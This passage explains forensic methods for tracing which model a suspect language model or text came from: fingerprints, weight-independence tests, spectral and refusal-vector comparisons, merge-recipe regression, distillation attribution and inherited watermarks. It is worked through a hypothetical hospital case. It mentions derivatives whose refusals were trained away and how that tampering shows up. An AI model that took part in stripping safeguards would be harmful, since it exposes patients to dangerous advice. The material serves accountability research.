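A system prompt doesn't change the weights, but it puts new text before the secret prompt, and the model may not have learned to give the secret response in that context. The service may also block the secret prompt. Li and colleagues found that a filter for off-topic messages flagged 133 of 144 attempts to use the fixed questions of an earlier fingerprinting method, but only 3 of AdaptPrint's 54 tailored questions. Neither method used planted fingerprints, but a planted prompt has the same disadvantage as the fixed questions, because the developer can't freely rewrite it to suit a medical chatbot, for example.

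None of the comparisons above included planted fingerprints, so they don't show how often these fingerprints survive each of these changes. Hu and colleagues note in the LLMPrint paper that planting a fingerprint can also make a model slightly worse, and that it is too late to plant one in a model people have already downloaded.

Planted fingerprints are better than the other methods in this section at distinguishing inherited weights from distillation. A model distilled from another's ordinary answers may share the original's habits and mistakes, but it would probably never have seen the secret prompt, so a correct response to that prompt would suggest that the suspect inherited weights. Like a detected watermark, the response would identify only the model family.

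### From the model to the text

Suppose several of these tests indicate that the chatbot company built its product from the popular open model. Zhang and colleagues warn against relying on a Stemma score alone for attribution or enforcement, so the investigator also obtains development records that confirm the result. The investigator now knows which model the chatbot was built from, but still has no evidence that the chatbot wrote the hospital notice.

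If the investigator can get log-probabilities for the notice's wording, they can compare how well different models predict it. The usual measure is the average negative log-likelihood per token:

NLL = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens, and *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability the model gives token *i* based on the tokens before it. A lower NLL means a better prediction. Li and colleagues tried this with two Llama and two Qwen models, collecting 50 replies from each. Each model generally gave the lowest NLL to its own replies.

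That experiment had only four possible authors, and nobody had edited the replies. The investigator would have to compare the chatbot with close relatives and guess the prompt that produced the notice. Suppose the notice has 600 tokens, with an NLL per token of 1.10 under the chatbot's model and 1.12 under the "uncensored" version. The total difference is 600 × 0.02 = 12, so the text is e¹², or about 160,000, times as probable under the chatbot's model. But a different guess about the prompt could change either NLL by more than 0.02 and reverse the result. The comparison also leaves out any model the investigator hasn't found and the possibility that a person wrote the notice.

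The investigator could instead ask the chatbot to write a notice telling patients to stop taking the heart drug. A close match to the original notice would show that the chatbot can write such a notice, but the open model's other derivatives might produce one just as similar. To show that the chatbot wrote the original, the investigator would still need the company's record of the conversation.

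## What can weights reveal about a model's ancestry?

An investigator who has a suspect model's weights can look in them for structure inherited from another model, instead of inferring ancestry from the suspect model's replies. In the hospital case, anyone can compare the three published versions with the popular open model, and a court or regulator might obtain the chatbot company's weights file.

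### Why separately trained models have different weights

A new model's weights start as random numbers, which training then adjusts step by step. Many different sets of weights would work equally well, and the set a model ends up with depends on those starting numbers. Two developers could therefore use the same design and data and still get very different weights.

Part of the difference between two models' weights is only a difference in order. Much of a language model consists of layers with thousands of hidden units, small calculations whose results the model combines. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the model's outputs the same. Ordinary training doesn't favor any particular order, so unit 7,000 in one model might do what unit 12 does in another, or many units might share that work.

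Henry (2026), in *The Weights Already Know*, demonstrated a similar effect in small classification networks. When two networks learned the same task from different random starting weights, the directions of their internal activity overlapped no more than by chance. After Henry rotated one network's coordinates to line up with the other's, the overlap rose to 0.99 in the early layers. In those layers, the networks had learned almost the same thing but represented it in different coordinates.

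Fine-tuning starts from the parent's finished weights, so the derivative normally keeps the parent's order and coordinates. Fine-tuning also changes the strongest patterns in the weights very little, according to research cited in *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). By the paper's own measure of difference, four fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B were on average 0.0002 from the original, while four unrelated models were 0.0183 away, about 90 times as far.

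### Testing for a shared starting point

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) develops a statistical test of the null hypothesis that two models started from independent random weights. A student model trained from scratch on a teacher's answers counts as independent of the teacher, so the test can distinguish inherited weights from this kind of distillation.

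The test relies on the arbitrary order of the hidden units. If two models are independent, shuffling the units of one should make it neither more nor less similar to the other. If one descends from the other, unit 12 in the child should still resemble unit 12 in the parent, and shuffling will destroy that match. The basic version works as follows:

1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are.
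2. Shuffle the hidden units of the first model at random, moving each unit's connections with it.
3. Measure the similarity again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Count how many versions, including the original, are at least as similar to the second model as the original is. The p-value is that count divided by the total number of versions.

With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. Getting much smaller values this way would take too long, so Zhu and colleagues also developed a shortcut. Software pairs each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, using every unit once and making the pairs as similar as possible overall. It then checks whether paired units have the same position, using Spearman's rank correlation:

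r = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ᵢ² / (*h*(*h*² − 1))

Here *h* is the number of hidden units and *d*ᵢ is the difference between the two positions in pair *i*. Suppose the first three of a layer's five units match their counterparts' positions and the last two are swapped. The differences are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, so r = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9. In a layer of Llama 2 7B, which has about 11,000 hidden units, r would rarely be more than 0.03 from zero by chance. The software turns each layer's r into a p-value and combines them with the same sum of logarithms that the Lineup test uses.

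The p-values are exact as long as the first model's training treated all hidden units alike, as standard training methods do. They require no assumptions about the second model's training, which helps when its maker won't cooperate.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. Llemma, a math model derived from Llama 2 through further training on 750 billion tokens, had a p-value against Llama 2 below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the software to represent. Four models unrelated to Llama 2 had p-values between 0.16 and 0.88. Comparing outputs worked less well on the same models, since Code Llama, a Llama 2 derivative, differed more from Llama 2 than two independently trained models did. The team also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, is related to Llama 2 70B.

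Such tiny p-values rule out coincidence, but they don't measure how much of the parent remains. They also don't show which model came first, and two fine-tunes of the same parent will test as related to each other.

### When the architecture has changed

The shortcut fails if someone has shuffled the suspect model's hidden units, and it can't compare layers of different sizes. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another version for the type of layer that most recent language models use. In these layers, each hidden unit multiplies the results of two calculations, called "gate" and "up". Moving one calculation without the other changes the model's behavior, so anyone who shuffles the units has to move both together.

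The investigator runs the same text through both models and pairs their hidden units twice, once by their gate values and once by their up values. The two pairings should mostly agree if the models are related, whatever order the units are in, but there is no reason for them to agree if the models are unrelated. Zhu and colleagues have not proved that the test's result is a true p-value, but it behaved like one. The results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 across 141 unrelated pairs of models, and were practically zero for every related pair.

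This version also works on single layers, which makes it useful for pruned models. Zhu and colleagues used it to trace each layer of Llama-3.2-1B to a layer of its parent, Llama-3.1-8B, a link between models that Ritch's weight comparison had missed. They did the same for Llama-3.2-3B and identified the hidden units that Meta had probably kept when it reduced each layer from 14,336 units to 8,192.

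Retraining a layer did not hide the relationship either. The team replaced each of the 32 gate-and-up layers in a Llama 2 fine-tune, one at a time, with a randomly initialized layer and trained it to imitate the original. The value for the retrained layer was still close to zero. For models without such layers, the team trained a gate-and-up layer to imitate each model's own layer and compared the imitations. This gave a value of 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and one of its fine-tunes.

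### Comparing attention spectra

GhostSpec, the method from Wang and colleagues, needs no text to run through the models. It looks at the attention layers, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. Each layer has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. GhostSpec combines them into two products:

*M*qk = *W*q *W*kᵀ and *M*vo = *W*v *W*o

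Comparing products of weight matrices, rather than the individual matrices, avoids false differences between models. For example, doubling every query weight and halving every key weight changes both matrices but leaves their product and the model's behavior the same.

GhostSpec then applies singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate patterns and gives the strength of each one, its singular value. The software keeps the largest singular values, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and calculates the mean squared difference between the two models' lists. A derivative may have more or fewer layers than its parent, so the software looks for the best match between the two sequences of layers, keeping them in order and adding a penalty for each layer it skips. Finally it converts the average difference *d* into a similarity score:

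Similarity = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*d* − τ)))

A score near 1 means the spectra are very similar, and a score of 0.5 means that *d* equals the cutoff τ. The constant *k* sets how sharply the score changes around the cutoff.

On 55 pairs of models, GhostSpec had an F1 score of 0.987. That score is probably optimistic because Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on those same pairs. When compared with Llama 2 7B, Llemma scored 0.95 and a heavily pruned 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 0.89, but OPT-6.7B, an unrelated model from Meta, still scored 0.50.

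A spectrum contains only the strengths of the patterns. Two unrelated models could therefore have similar spectra because their developers chose similar designs and training methods. This makes GhostSpec weaker evidence of common descent than the pairing of thousands of individual units.

### Comparing internal activity

Models can also inherit characteristic internal activity, which an investigator with the weights can record while the model runs. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use the activity associated with refusing harmful requests. They give a model harmful and harmless prompts and record the vector (list of numbers) that represents each prompt's last token at each layer. At each layer, they subtract the average vector for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones and scale the result to length 1. They average these scaled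 vectors over the middle layers to get one refusal vector for the model.

The similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their refusal vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Among eight independently trained models, no pair scored above 0.031. The models could still refuse requests for the same reasons because, like Henry's networks, they could represent the same distinction in different coordinates.

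In a closed-set test, Xu and Sheng used the method on 76 derivatives of six model families and assigned all of them to the right family. The derivatives included quantized, fine-tuned and merged models but no pruned ones. In a separate comparison of Llama 3.1 8B's derivatives, a pruned model scored only 0.29 to 0.34 against the others. Xu and Sheng suggest treating anything below 0.2 as unknown, but they chose this limit after seeing the scores.

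Two models modified to stop refusing scored 0.47 and 0.50. In the hospital case, the "uncensored" version might therefore still be traceable by its refusal vector, though with a lower score than an ordinary fine-tune. Xu and Sheng suggest that this drop could itself be a sign of tampering.

*ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) records a model's attention instead of its refusals. It uses 60 pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". For each pair, it measures how the changed word shifts the model's attention and keeps the three largest singular values from every part of every attention layer. It then checks whether pairs that produce similar shifts in one model also do so in the other, so it can compare models with different numbers of layers. The method takes about five minutes for a 7-billion-parameter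 model on one GPU.

The table shows the similarity scores that each team reported. Each method has its own scale, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Models compared | GhostSpec | Refusal vectors | AttnDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and fine-tuned | 0.95–0.98 | 0.68–0.96 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Original and quantized | No result | 0.97–0.99 | No result |
| Original and pruned | 0.89–0.98 | 0.29–0.34, against other derivatives | 0.99–1.00 |
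| Original and merged, by combining weights | 0.98 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Unrelated models | Usually near 0, but up to 0.78 | Up to 0.03 | Usually below 0.22, with exceptions |

In a test of AttnDiff on 36 related and 33 unrelated models, a threshold of 0.25 identified every related model but also misclassified about 8 unrelated ones as related. A threshold of 0.90 produced no false positives but missed 8 related models. Because the test included only 33 unrelated models, the actual false positive rate at 0.90 could still be as high as 9%.

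### Telling parent from child

A similarity score is the same whichever model came first, so an investigator needs other evidence to tell which model descended from the other. Release dates help, but a company can finish a model long before releasing it.

Changes that are hard to reverse can show which of two related models came first. Rounding weights to 4 bits destroys information, so if one model's weights are rounded versions of another's, the rounded model is almost certainly the child. Similarly, if a small model's hidden units match a subset of a larger model's, someone probably pruned the larger one. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves no such obvious sign. In their 2024 work on recovering whole family trees of models, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen found that some statistical properties of weights change steadily in one direction during training. Comparing these properties can indicate which of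 two related models had more training.

Distances between models' weights can help an investigator work out the shape of their family tree. Suppose models A and B are 0.02 apart, B and C are 0.03 apart, and A and C are 0.05 apart. B is then probably between the other two, but any of the three could be the ancestor of the other two. If the investigator knows that A is the published base model, the likely order is A, B, C.

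Real distances may be less helpful. The compressed copy in the hospital case came from the "uncensored" version, but distance alone might not make this obvious. On Ritch's scale, 4-bit rounding moved a model 0.258 and a short fine-tune moved one 0.0176. If those two changes are unrelated, the compressed copy would be 0.258 from the "uncensored" version and √(0.258² + 0.0176²), or 0.2586, from the original. The investigator would do better to check whether the compressed copy contains the edits that suppress refusals.

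Zhu and colleagues leave reconstructing complete family trees to future work. For example, their test shows that Llemma is related to both Llama 2 and Code Llama, but it doesn't show that Llemma's developers started from Code Llama.

### The dispute over Pangu

In July 2025, Yoon and colleagues claimed in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. They measured the spread of the attention weights within each layer and found that this spread rose and fell from layer to layer in nearly the same way in both models. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model. It acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had followed the licenses. Critics objected that the method also gave high similarity scores to models with no known connection.

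Wang and colleagues later used GhostSpec to compare Pangu with seven other models. Pangu scored 0.93 against Qwen2.5-14B, while OpenMath-Nemotron-14B, a documented fine-tune of that Qwen model, scored 0.96 against it, so Pangu looked almost as close to Qwen as a known derivative. Pangu also scored 0.95 against OpenMath-Nemotron-14B, but zero against Llama-2-13B and StableLM-2-12B.

But GhostSpec also gave a score of 0.78 to Llama-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B, which come from different companies and have no documented common ancestor. That is slightly higher than the 0.77 it gave to Pangu and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. Pangu's 0.93 is well above both, but eight models make only 28 pairs, too few to show how often unrelated models score that high. Wang and colleagues conclude that there may be a connection, but that confirming it would take more evidence.

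Both methods reduce the weights to summary statistics, and a similar design or training method could affect both statistics in the same way, so their agreement is weaker support than it might seem. A better test would pair individual units or weights in the two models, because unrelated developers should not end up with thousands of matching pairs by using similar methods. Huawei could also release copies of Pangu from the earliest stages of training. If it trained the model from scratch, the weights in these copies should gradually move away from random numbers.

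### Nemotron and Qwen

NVIDIA's Nemotron models are a good test for lineage methods because public documents describe where many of them came from. Some began as Qwen models, some as Meta's Llama models, and others as models that NVIDIA trained itself. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) checked whether the results of two methods, developed separately by the technology companies Cisco and VAIL, matched these documents.

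Cisco's method combines five measures of similarity between weights. VAIL's method runs a fixed series of tokens through each model, analyzes the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, and reduces them to a list of numbers. The team ranked every model in a catalog by its similarity to each Nemotron model, then counted the Qwen models among the 15 closest of 184 for Cisco's method and the 100 closest of 1,159 for VAIL's.

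| Documented origin of the Nemotron models | Qwen's share of the closest models, by weights (Cisco) | By behavior (VAIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalog | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order. When the team randomly reassigned the models to groups 100,000 times, a pattern this strong almost never appeared (p = 0.00001 for Cisco and 0.00002 for VAIL).

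The models that NVIDIA trained itself had about the expected share of Qwen neighbors when compared by weights, but a larger share than expected when compared by behavior. NVIDIA has documented using Qwen models to generate training data, which could make its own models behave more like Qwen without inheriting any weights. Chang and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind but can't rule out that differences between the catalogs or the methods caused the result.

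These are group averages, and individual models varied widely. By VAIL's measure, Qwen's share of a Qwen-based model's 100 nearest neighbors ranged from 0% to 54%, so at least one documented derivative had no Qwen neighbors. Some shares may be low partly because other Nemotron models made from Qwen are among the neighbors but count as NVIDIA's.

The behavioral results also depend on what a method measures. Bruckner's comparison of one-word answers placed Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5 closer to Qwen than to Llama, its documented ancestor. But in VAIL's catalog, none of the nine Llama-based models, including this one, had more than 18% Qwen neighbors.

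Chang and colleagues used the documents, not the similarity scores, to decide which model was the parent. They consider descent proven only by official documentation that names the parent and the method, verification of the model files, or an authoritative outside analysis. Similar weights are only a reason to look for that proof.

### Traces of the chip

Traces of a model's random starting weights can also provide evidence about the hardware that produced them. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026) uses such traces to infer which chips several Chinese companies used. Blackwell is NVIDIA's newer generation of AI chips, and exporting them to China requires a US license.

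The "random" numbers that fill a model before training come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed, so the same seed and settings always produce the same sequence. A graphics processor splits this work among threads, or parallel streams of calculation, and the thread count depends on how many cores the chip has. The same seed can therefore produce a different arrangement of numbers on a different chip. Training doesn't completely erase these starting values, so researchers can look for the seed and thread count that best reproduce what remains of them.

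Unemployment Labs found that six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 matched chips with 148 cores, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro and Ling-3.1-flash matched chips with 152. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper, NVIDIA's previous generation.

The search covered about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout, so the best match expected by chance was about 8 standard deviations above ordinary variation. The strongest match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also agreed with the developers' accounts for all 24 models whose training hardware had been disclosed. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, the researchers reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips.

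The match is strong evidence about how someone created the starting weights, but a company could create them on one chip and train the model on others. Owen points out in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (2026) that the whole finding rests on the inferred thread count. Specially configured AMD chips could produce the same pattern, and Unemployment Labs has ruled them out only for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though it considers them very unlikely for the other five. The traces also don't show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke export rules. In February, an unnamed US official had made a broader allegation in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia. The official gave no source for this and expected DeepSeek to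 remove technical signs of the chips before release.

Starting values can also be evidence of ancestry. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3, and Unemployment Labs suggests it may be K3 with further training. Most of Kimi K2.7-Code's weights are Hopper-era, but a small part matches Blackwell, which suggests Moonshot added new weights to an older model.

A shared seed doesn't prove that one model descends from another. A company can start two training runs from the same seed, and two companies might both leave the seed at their software's default. If the other settings also matched, the models would begin with identical weights, and Zhu and colleagues' test could classify them as related even though neither came from the other. In the hospital case, the seed couldn't distinguish the four versions, because all of them would have inherited their starting values from the same open model.

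## Can merged and distilled models be traced to their sources?

A family tree usually gives each model one parent, which works for fine-tunes and compressed copies. But one model in the hospital case has two parents, because it merges the "uncensored" version of the popular open model with a medical model. The tests in the last section could link it to either parent without identifying the other or showing how much each contributed.

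Measuring distances between models doesn't solve this, because a merged model can be closer to the ancestor than the models it was made from. In an example from Stemma, a weight-comparison prototype that shares its name with the multiple-choice test described earlier, two derivatives of one base model were 0.00082 and 0.00161 away from it. A 60/40 merge of the two was only 0.00068 away, because some of their changes canceled out. Software that treats greater distance from the ancestor as a sign of later descent could mistake the merge for the parent of the two models it was made from.

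### Working out a merge by hand

Let B be the popular open model, A the "uncensored" version and C the medical model, and suppose that both A and C are fine-tunes of B. Someone makes a merged model M from 60% of A's changes and 40% of C's:

M = B + 0.6(A − B) + 0.4(C − B)

The table follows three weights through this merge.

| Weight | B | A | C | A − B | C − B | M | M − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
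| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 2 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

An investigator who has all four files but not the recipe needs to find the shares α and γ for which M − B = α(A − B) + γ(C − B). Only C changed the second weight, so 0.08 = 0.20γ and γ is 0.4. Only A changed the third, so 0.12 = 0.20α and α is 0.6. These shares also match the change in the first weight, since 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.10.

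In a real merge, both parents have usually changed most of the weights, and rounding adds small errors. Software therefore uses least-squares regression, which finds the shares that make the total squared error as small as possible. For these three weights, the best shares satisfy two equations:

0.05α + 0.01γ = 0.034

0.01α + 0.05γ = 0.026

The numbers come from multiplying pairs of difference columns row by row and adding the results. For example, A − B multiplied by itself gives 0.05, and A − B multiplied by M − B gives 0.034. The solution is again α = 0.6 and γ = 0.4.

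The regression uses differences because the raw weights of A, B and C are nearly identical in practice. Many mixtures would fit them almost equally well, so small errors could change the answer completely. Subtracting B leaves only what each fine-tune changed.

Now suppose the investigator doesn't know about C. The equations reduce to 0.05α = 0.034, which gives α = 0.68 and leaves 32% for B. M now looks like a diluted copy of A. A's share is too high because A and C both raised the first weight, and the regression attributes some of C's change to A. Separate fine-tunes of a full-size model usually overlap less than this, so A's share would probably stay close to 0.6.

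This fit leaves about a quarter of the squared change in M unexplained, so the investigator can still tell that something is wrong. But the investigator can't identify C from the unexplained part, which could also come from fine-tuning after the merge.

### How modelDNA recovers recipes

*modelDNA* applies this regression to models on Hugging Face without downloading them in full. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes, which takes around two minutes. It samples 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each large matrix it examines. It computes the blocks' positions from the matrix's role, layer and size, so they are the same in every model of the same shape. If each weight in M is a 60/40 mixture of the corresponding weights in A and C, so is each sampled weight.

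The tool also tests for ordinary descent by comparing a suspect model with 37 base models on four features: the sampled weights, how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer, some short lists of weights that it reads in full, and singular values. It combines these comparisons into a probability, reports a match at 0.90 or above, and treats anything from 0.50 up to 0.90 as suggestive.

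The test set had 15 models whose publishers had documented the parent models. On the 13 that counted toward the score, the tool picked the right parent from eight candidates every time. It also produced no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs, though with a sample that small, the actual false positive rate could still be almost 3%. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66, which falls in the suggestive range.

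The developers expected the tool to decline the other two models. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers, because it can't yet line up models with different numbers of layers. It gave no verdict on a copy in a 4-bit format that it can't unpack, though it ranked the true parent first.

It also made two smaller mistakes among the 13. It labeled a light fine-tune of Llama 2 as a quantized copy, and it placed AlphaMonarch-7B in the Mistral family but missed the merges in its ancestry. The automatic scan flags a possible merge only when a model matches two families, but people usually merge fine-tunes of the same base. An investigator who suspects a merge therefore has to list the possible parents and run the regression separately.

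The developers tried the regression on three models with known recipes or parents.

| Model | Known sources | Recovered shares | Tool's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe-7B-slerp | Two parents, in proportions that vary by layer | 0.644 and 0.356 overall | Merge |
| Monarch-7B | Three parents, at 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 | 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 | Ambiguous |
| AlphaMonarch-7B | Monarch-7B | 1.000 for Monarch-7B, about 0 for two decoys | Single parent |

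For NeuralPipe, the tool also recovered each parent's share layer by layer. In the attention layers, the recovered shares had a correlation of 0.999 with the published recipe. The main error was in the first layer outside the attention weights, where the two parents were so alike that no method could have told their shares apart.

The tool can recover the right shares and still not classify a model as a merge, as happened with Monarch. It classifies a model as a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent, because adding a second candidate can remove about 25% by chance even when the model is an ordinary fine-tune. Monarch's mixture removed only 22%. Two of Monarch's parents contained very similar changes, and its maker had used a method that randomly discards some of the changes before merging.

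AlphaMonarch also provided a real case of a missing parent. When the developers listed its grandparents as candidates but left out its parent, Monarch, the tool gave one grandparent a share of 0.44. The tool correctly did not classify AlphaMonarch as a merge of those candidates, but someone who looked only at the shares might have mistaken them for the proportions used to make the model.

The Stemma prototype made similar errors on four merges that its developer built for testing. It never identified a false parent, but on average it missed about a fifth of the true ones, and its estimates of each parent's share were off by 0.07. It did worst on two merges made with TIES, finding only 58% of the parents. TIES drops changes when the parents' weights moved in opposite directions.

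In the hospital case, the investigator could use either tool on the blended version if the medical model is public. If it is private, they can estimate the "uncensored" version's share but may never find out what the rest came from.

### Finding a distilled model's teacher

A distilled student may have none of its teacher's weights, so regression on weights can't find the teacher.

A distilled model's text may still be traceable to its teacher model. When Ko and colleagues used ATLAS on two models distilled from GPT's outputs, it attributed both to GPT, although one had started as a Qwen model and the other as a Llama model.

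If an earlier version of the student exists, an investigator can check what training changed. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, give the student and its earlier version the replies of each candidate teacher and measure how well each model predicts them. The score for a teacher is

*f* = NLL(earlier version) − NLL(student)

where NLL is the average negative log-likelihood per token, as in the comparison of texts described earlier. A high score means that training made the student much better at predicting that teacher's replies. The method, called DistillDetect, picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from it. When the team used only R1's final answers, without its written-out reasoning, the method got none of them right. That is a serious limitation for commercial teachers that hide their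 reasoning.

An outside investigator may not have the earlier version either. SCOUT, the method that Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, needs only current replies. It works as follows:

1. Send the same prompts, 200 in the main tests, to the student and to each candidate teacher.
2. Replace each word in the first 2,000 characters of each reply with its part of speech, and count sequences of three to five. "Let me try", for example, becomes verb, pronoun, verb.
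3. Average each teacher's counts to get its profile, leaving out the 15% of patterns that differ least among the teachers.
4. Measure the distance from each of the student's replies to each profile.
5. Adjust for how close the other candidate teachers are to that profile.

The adjustment in the last step is the normalization in the paper's title:

*Z* = (1/*N*) Σ (δᵢ − μᵢ) / σ

Here *N* is the number of prompts, δᵢ is the student's distance from the teacher's profile on prompt *i*, μᵢ is the other candidates' average distance from it on the same prompt, and σ is the spread of the other candidates' distances. The teacher with the lowest *Z* is the best match.

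Suppose a student's average distance is 0.30 from teacher P and 0.35 from teacher Q. If the other candidates average 0.32 from P with a spread of 0.04, and 0.50 from Q with a spread of 0.05, the student's scores are −0.5 for P and −3 for Q. SCOUT picks Q, even though the student is closer to P, because the other candidates are almost as close to P but much farther from Q. If the two lowest scores are too close together, SCOUT doesn't name a teacher.

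Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 12 public models that other groups had made by further training two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. SCOUT identified R1 as the source of all 12 from a list of ten candidates, with both math and conversation prompts. For ten of the models, the further training had used rewards or self-play without any new R1 replies, so R1's style remained detectable after that training.

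The researchers also trained two sets of 19 students, one on math and one on conversations, to test whether SCOUT could return no match. It found the teacher for 18 of the 19 math students and 15 of the 19 conversation students. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list of candidates, SCOUT did not match any student to a wrong teacher. Under the same conditions, DistillDetect matched between 3 and 12 students in each set to a wrong teacher.

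### Related teachers and later training

These results depend heavily on the list of candidates. In another test on seven students of R1, SCOUT picked R1 for all seven from the original ten candidates. When Jang and colleagues added the other six students to the list each time, SCOUT picked R1 only once, because the students' replies are too similar to R1's to single it out. DistillDetect still got six of the seven right, but it used each student's version from just before distillation. In a separate test with a version from just after distillation, it identified R1 for only 3 of 12 models.

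Training a student model on a second teacher's replies can make its first teacher harder to identify. Jang and colleagues took 18 students, each with a known teacher, and fine-tuned them on 1,000 replies from a different teacher. A quarter of the way through this second round, SCOUT identified the new teacher for 17 students, and by the end for all 18. The researchers then removed the new teacher from the list to test whether SCOUT could still identify the original among the three remaining candidates.

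| Share of the second round completed | Students matched to their first teacher |
|---|---|
| 2% | 18 of 18 |
| 5% | 15 of 18 |
| 100% | 6 of 18, the number expected from guessing |

A better method might find traces that SCOUT misses, but any method that uses only replies has limited accuracy. If two training histories are equally likely beforehand, the chance of identifying the right one is at most (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of replies they produce. TV ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical and the best possible accuracy is 50%, to 1, when they don't overlap.

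If the chatbot company trained its model first on one company's answers and later on another's, a test might therefore detect only the second company's answers. A negative result for the first company would not show that its answers were never used.

### Inherited watermarks

A watermark in the teacher's text can be more specific evidence than writing style, because other models should not share the watermark's key. Researchers call a watermark "radioactive" if a student model trained on the marked text picks up a detectable trace of it.

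In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter student on about 2,000 to 2,400 watermarked solutions to math problems, written by a 14-billion-parameter teacher. They did this with each of three watermarks, including SynthID-Text, and detected all three in the students. Their test gave each student the beginning of a solution from its own training data and checked whether it predicted the tokens that the watermark favored. An investigator using this test therefore needs the teacher's original solutions, the watermark key and access to the student's predictions.

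Finding the watermark in the student's ordinary writing is harder. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, trained a Llama model on 200,000 watermarked question-and-answer pairs. They then tested the model's replies to unrelated prompts for the watermark, a million tokens at a time. The table gives the median p-values.

| Preceding tokens that set the watermark's pattern | Red-green | SynthID-Text |
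|---|---|---|
| None | Below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰⁰ | Below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰ |
| One | Below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰ | Below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ |
| Two | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| Three | 0.14 | 0.64 |

A pattern that depends on more preceding tokens is harder to learn, because each combination of tokens appears less often in the training data. Sander and colleagues also used three preceding tokens, but they tested the student on passages it had already seen. The version of SynthID-Text described earlier uses four, so a student of a model that uses it would probably show no detectable watermark in its ordinary writing. Even with two preceding tokens, detecting the red-green mark at a p-value of 0.002 took about 100,000 tokens, and the hospital notice has only about 600.

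Tests for inherited watermarks can also produce false alarms. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports that a watermark passed from a teacher to a student with a different architecture. But some students trained on unmarked text also tested positive, slightly more often than the intended 1%. The paper therefore recommends including such students when setting the threshold.

A student model may acquire a mark from its teacher without training on the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher only scored the student's answers, but the student still acquired a detectable mark, which remained after further training.

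*Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) points out that ordinary distillation doesn't train a student to reproduce planted responses or watermarks in the teacher's weights. A suspect model that has the developer's text watermark but not the planted response may therefore have been distilled from the developer's model, although fine-tuning might also have erased the response.

### Ancestry and cause

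Suppose the regression shows that the blended model in the hospital case took 60% of its weight changes from the "uncensored" version and 40% from the medical model. Those percentages don't measure responsibility for the notice. The medical model and the original open model might both refuse to tell patients to stop taking a heart drug. If so, the blended model's compliance could be due entirely to the person who trained the refusals away. Casper and colleagues warn that when many people modify a model in turn, any one of them can introduce harmful behavior, and it becomes harder to decide who is accountable.

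With the weights, the investigator can test what each parent contributed by rebuilding the merge without that parent. B + 0.6(A − B) keeps the "uncensored" changes and leaves out the medical ones. If this model complies with requests for such notices as often as the blend does, the medical model wasn't needed for compliance, though it might have made the notice more convincing. The investigator should also test B + 0.4(C − B) and B alone. If either parent's changes would have been enough, removing one parent at a time would wrongly suggest that neither contributed.

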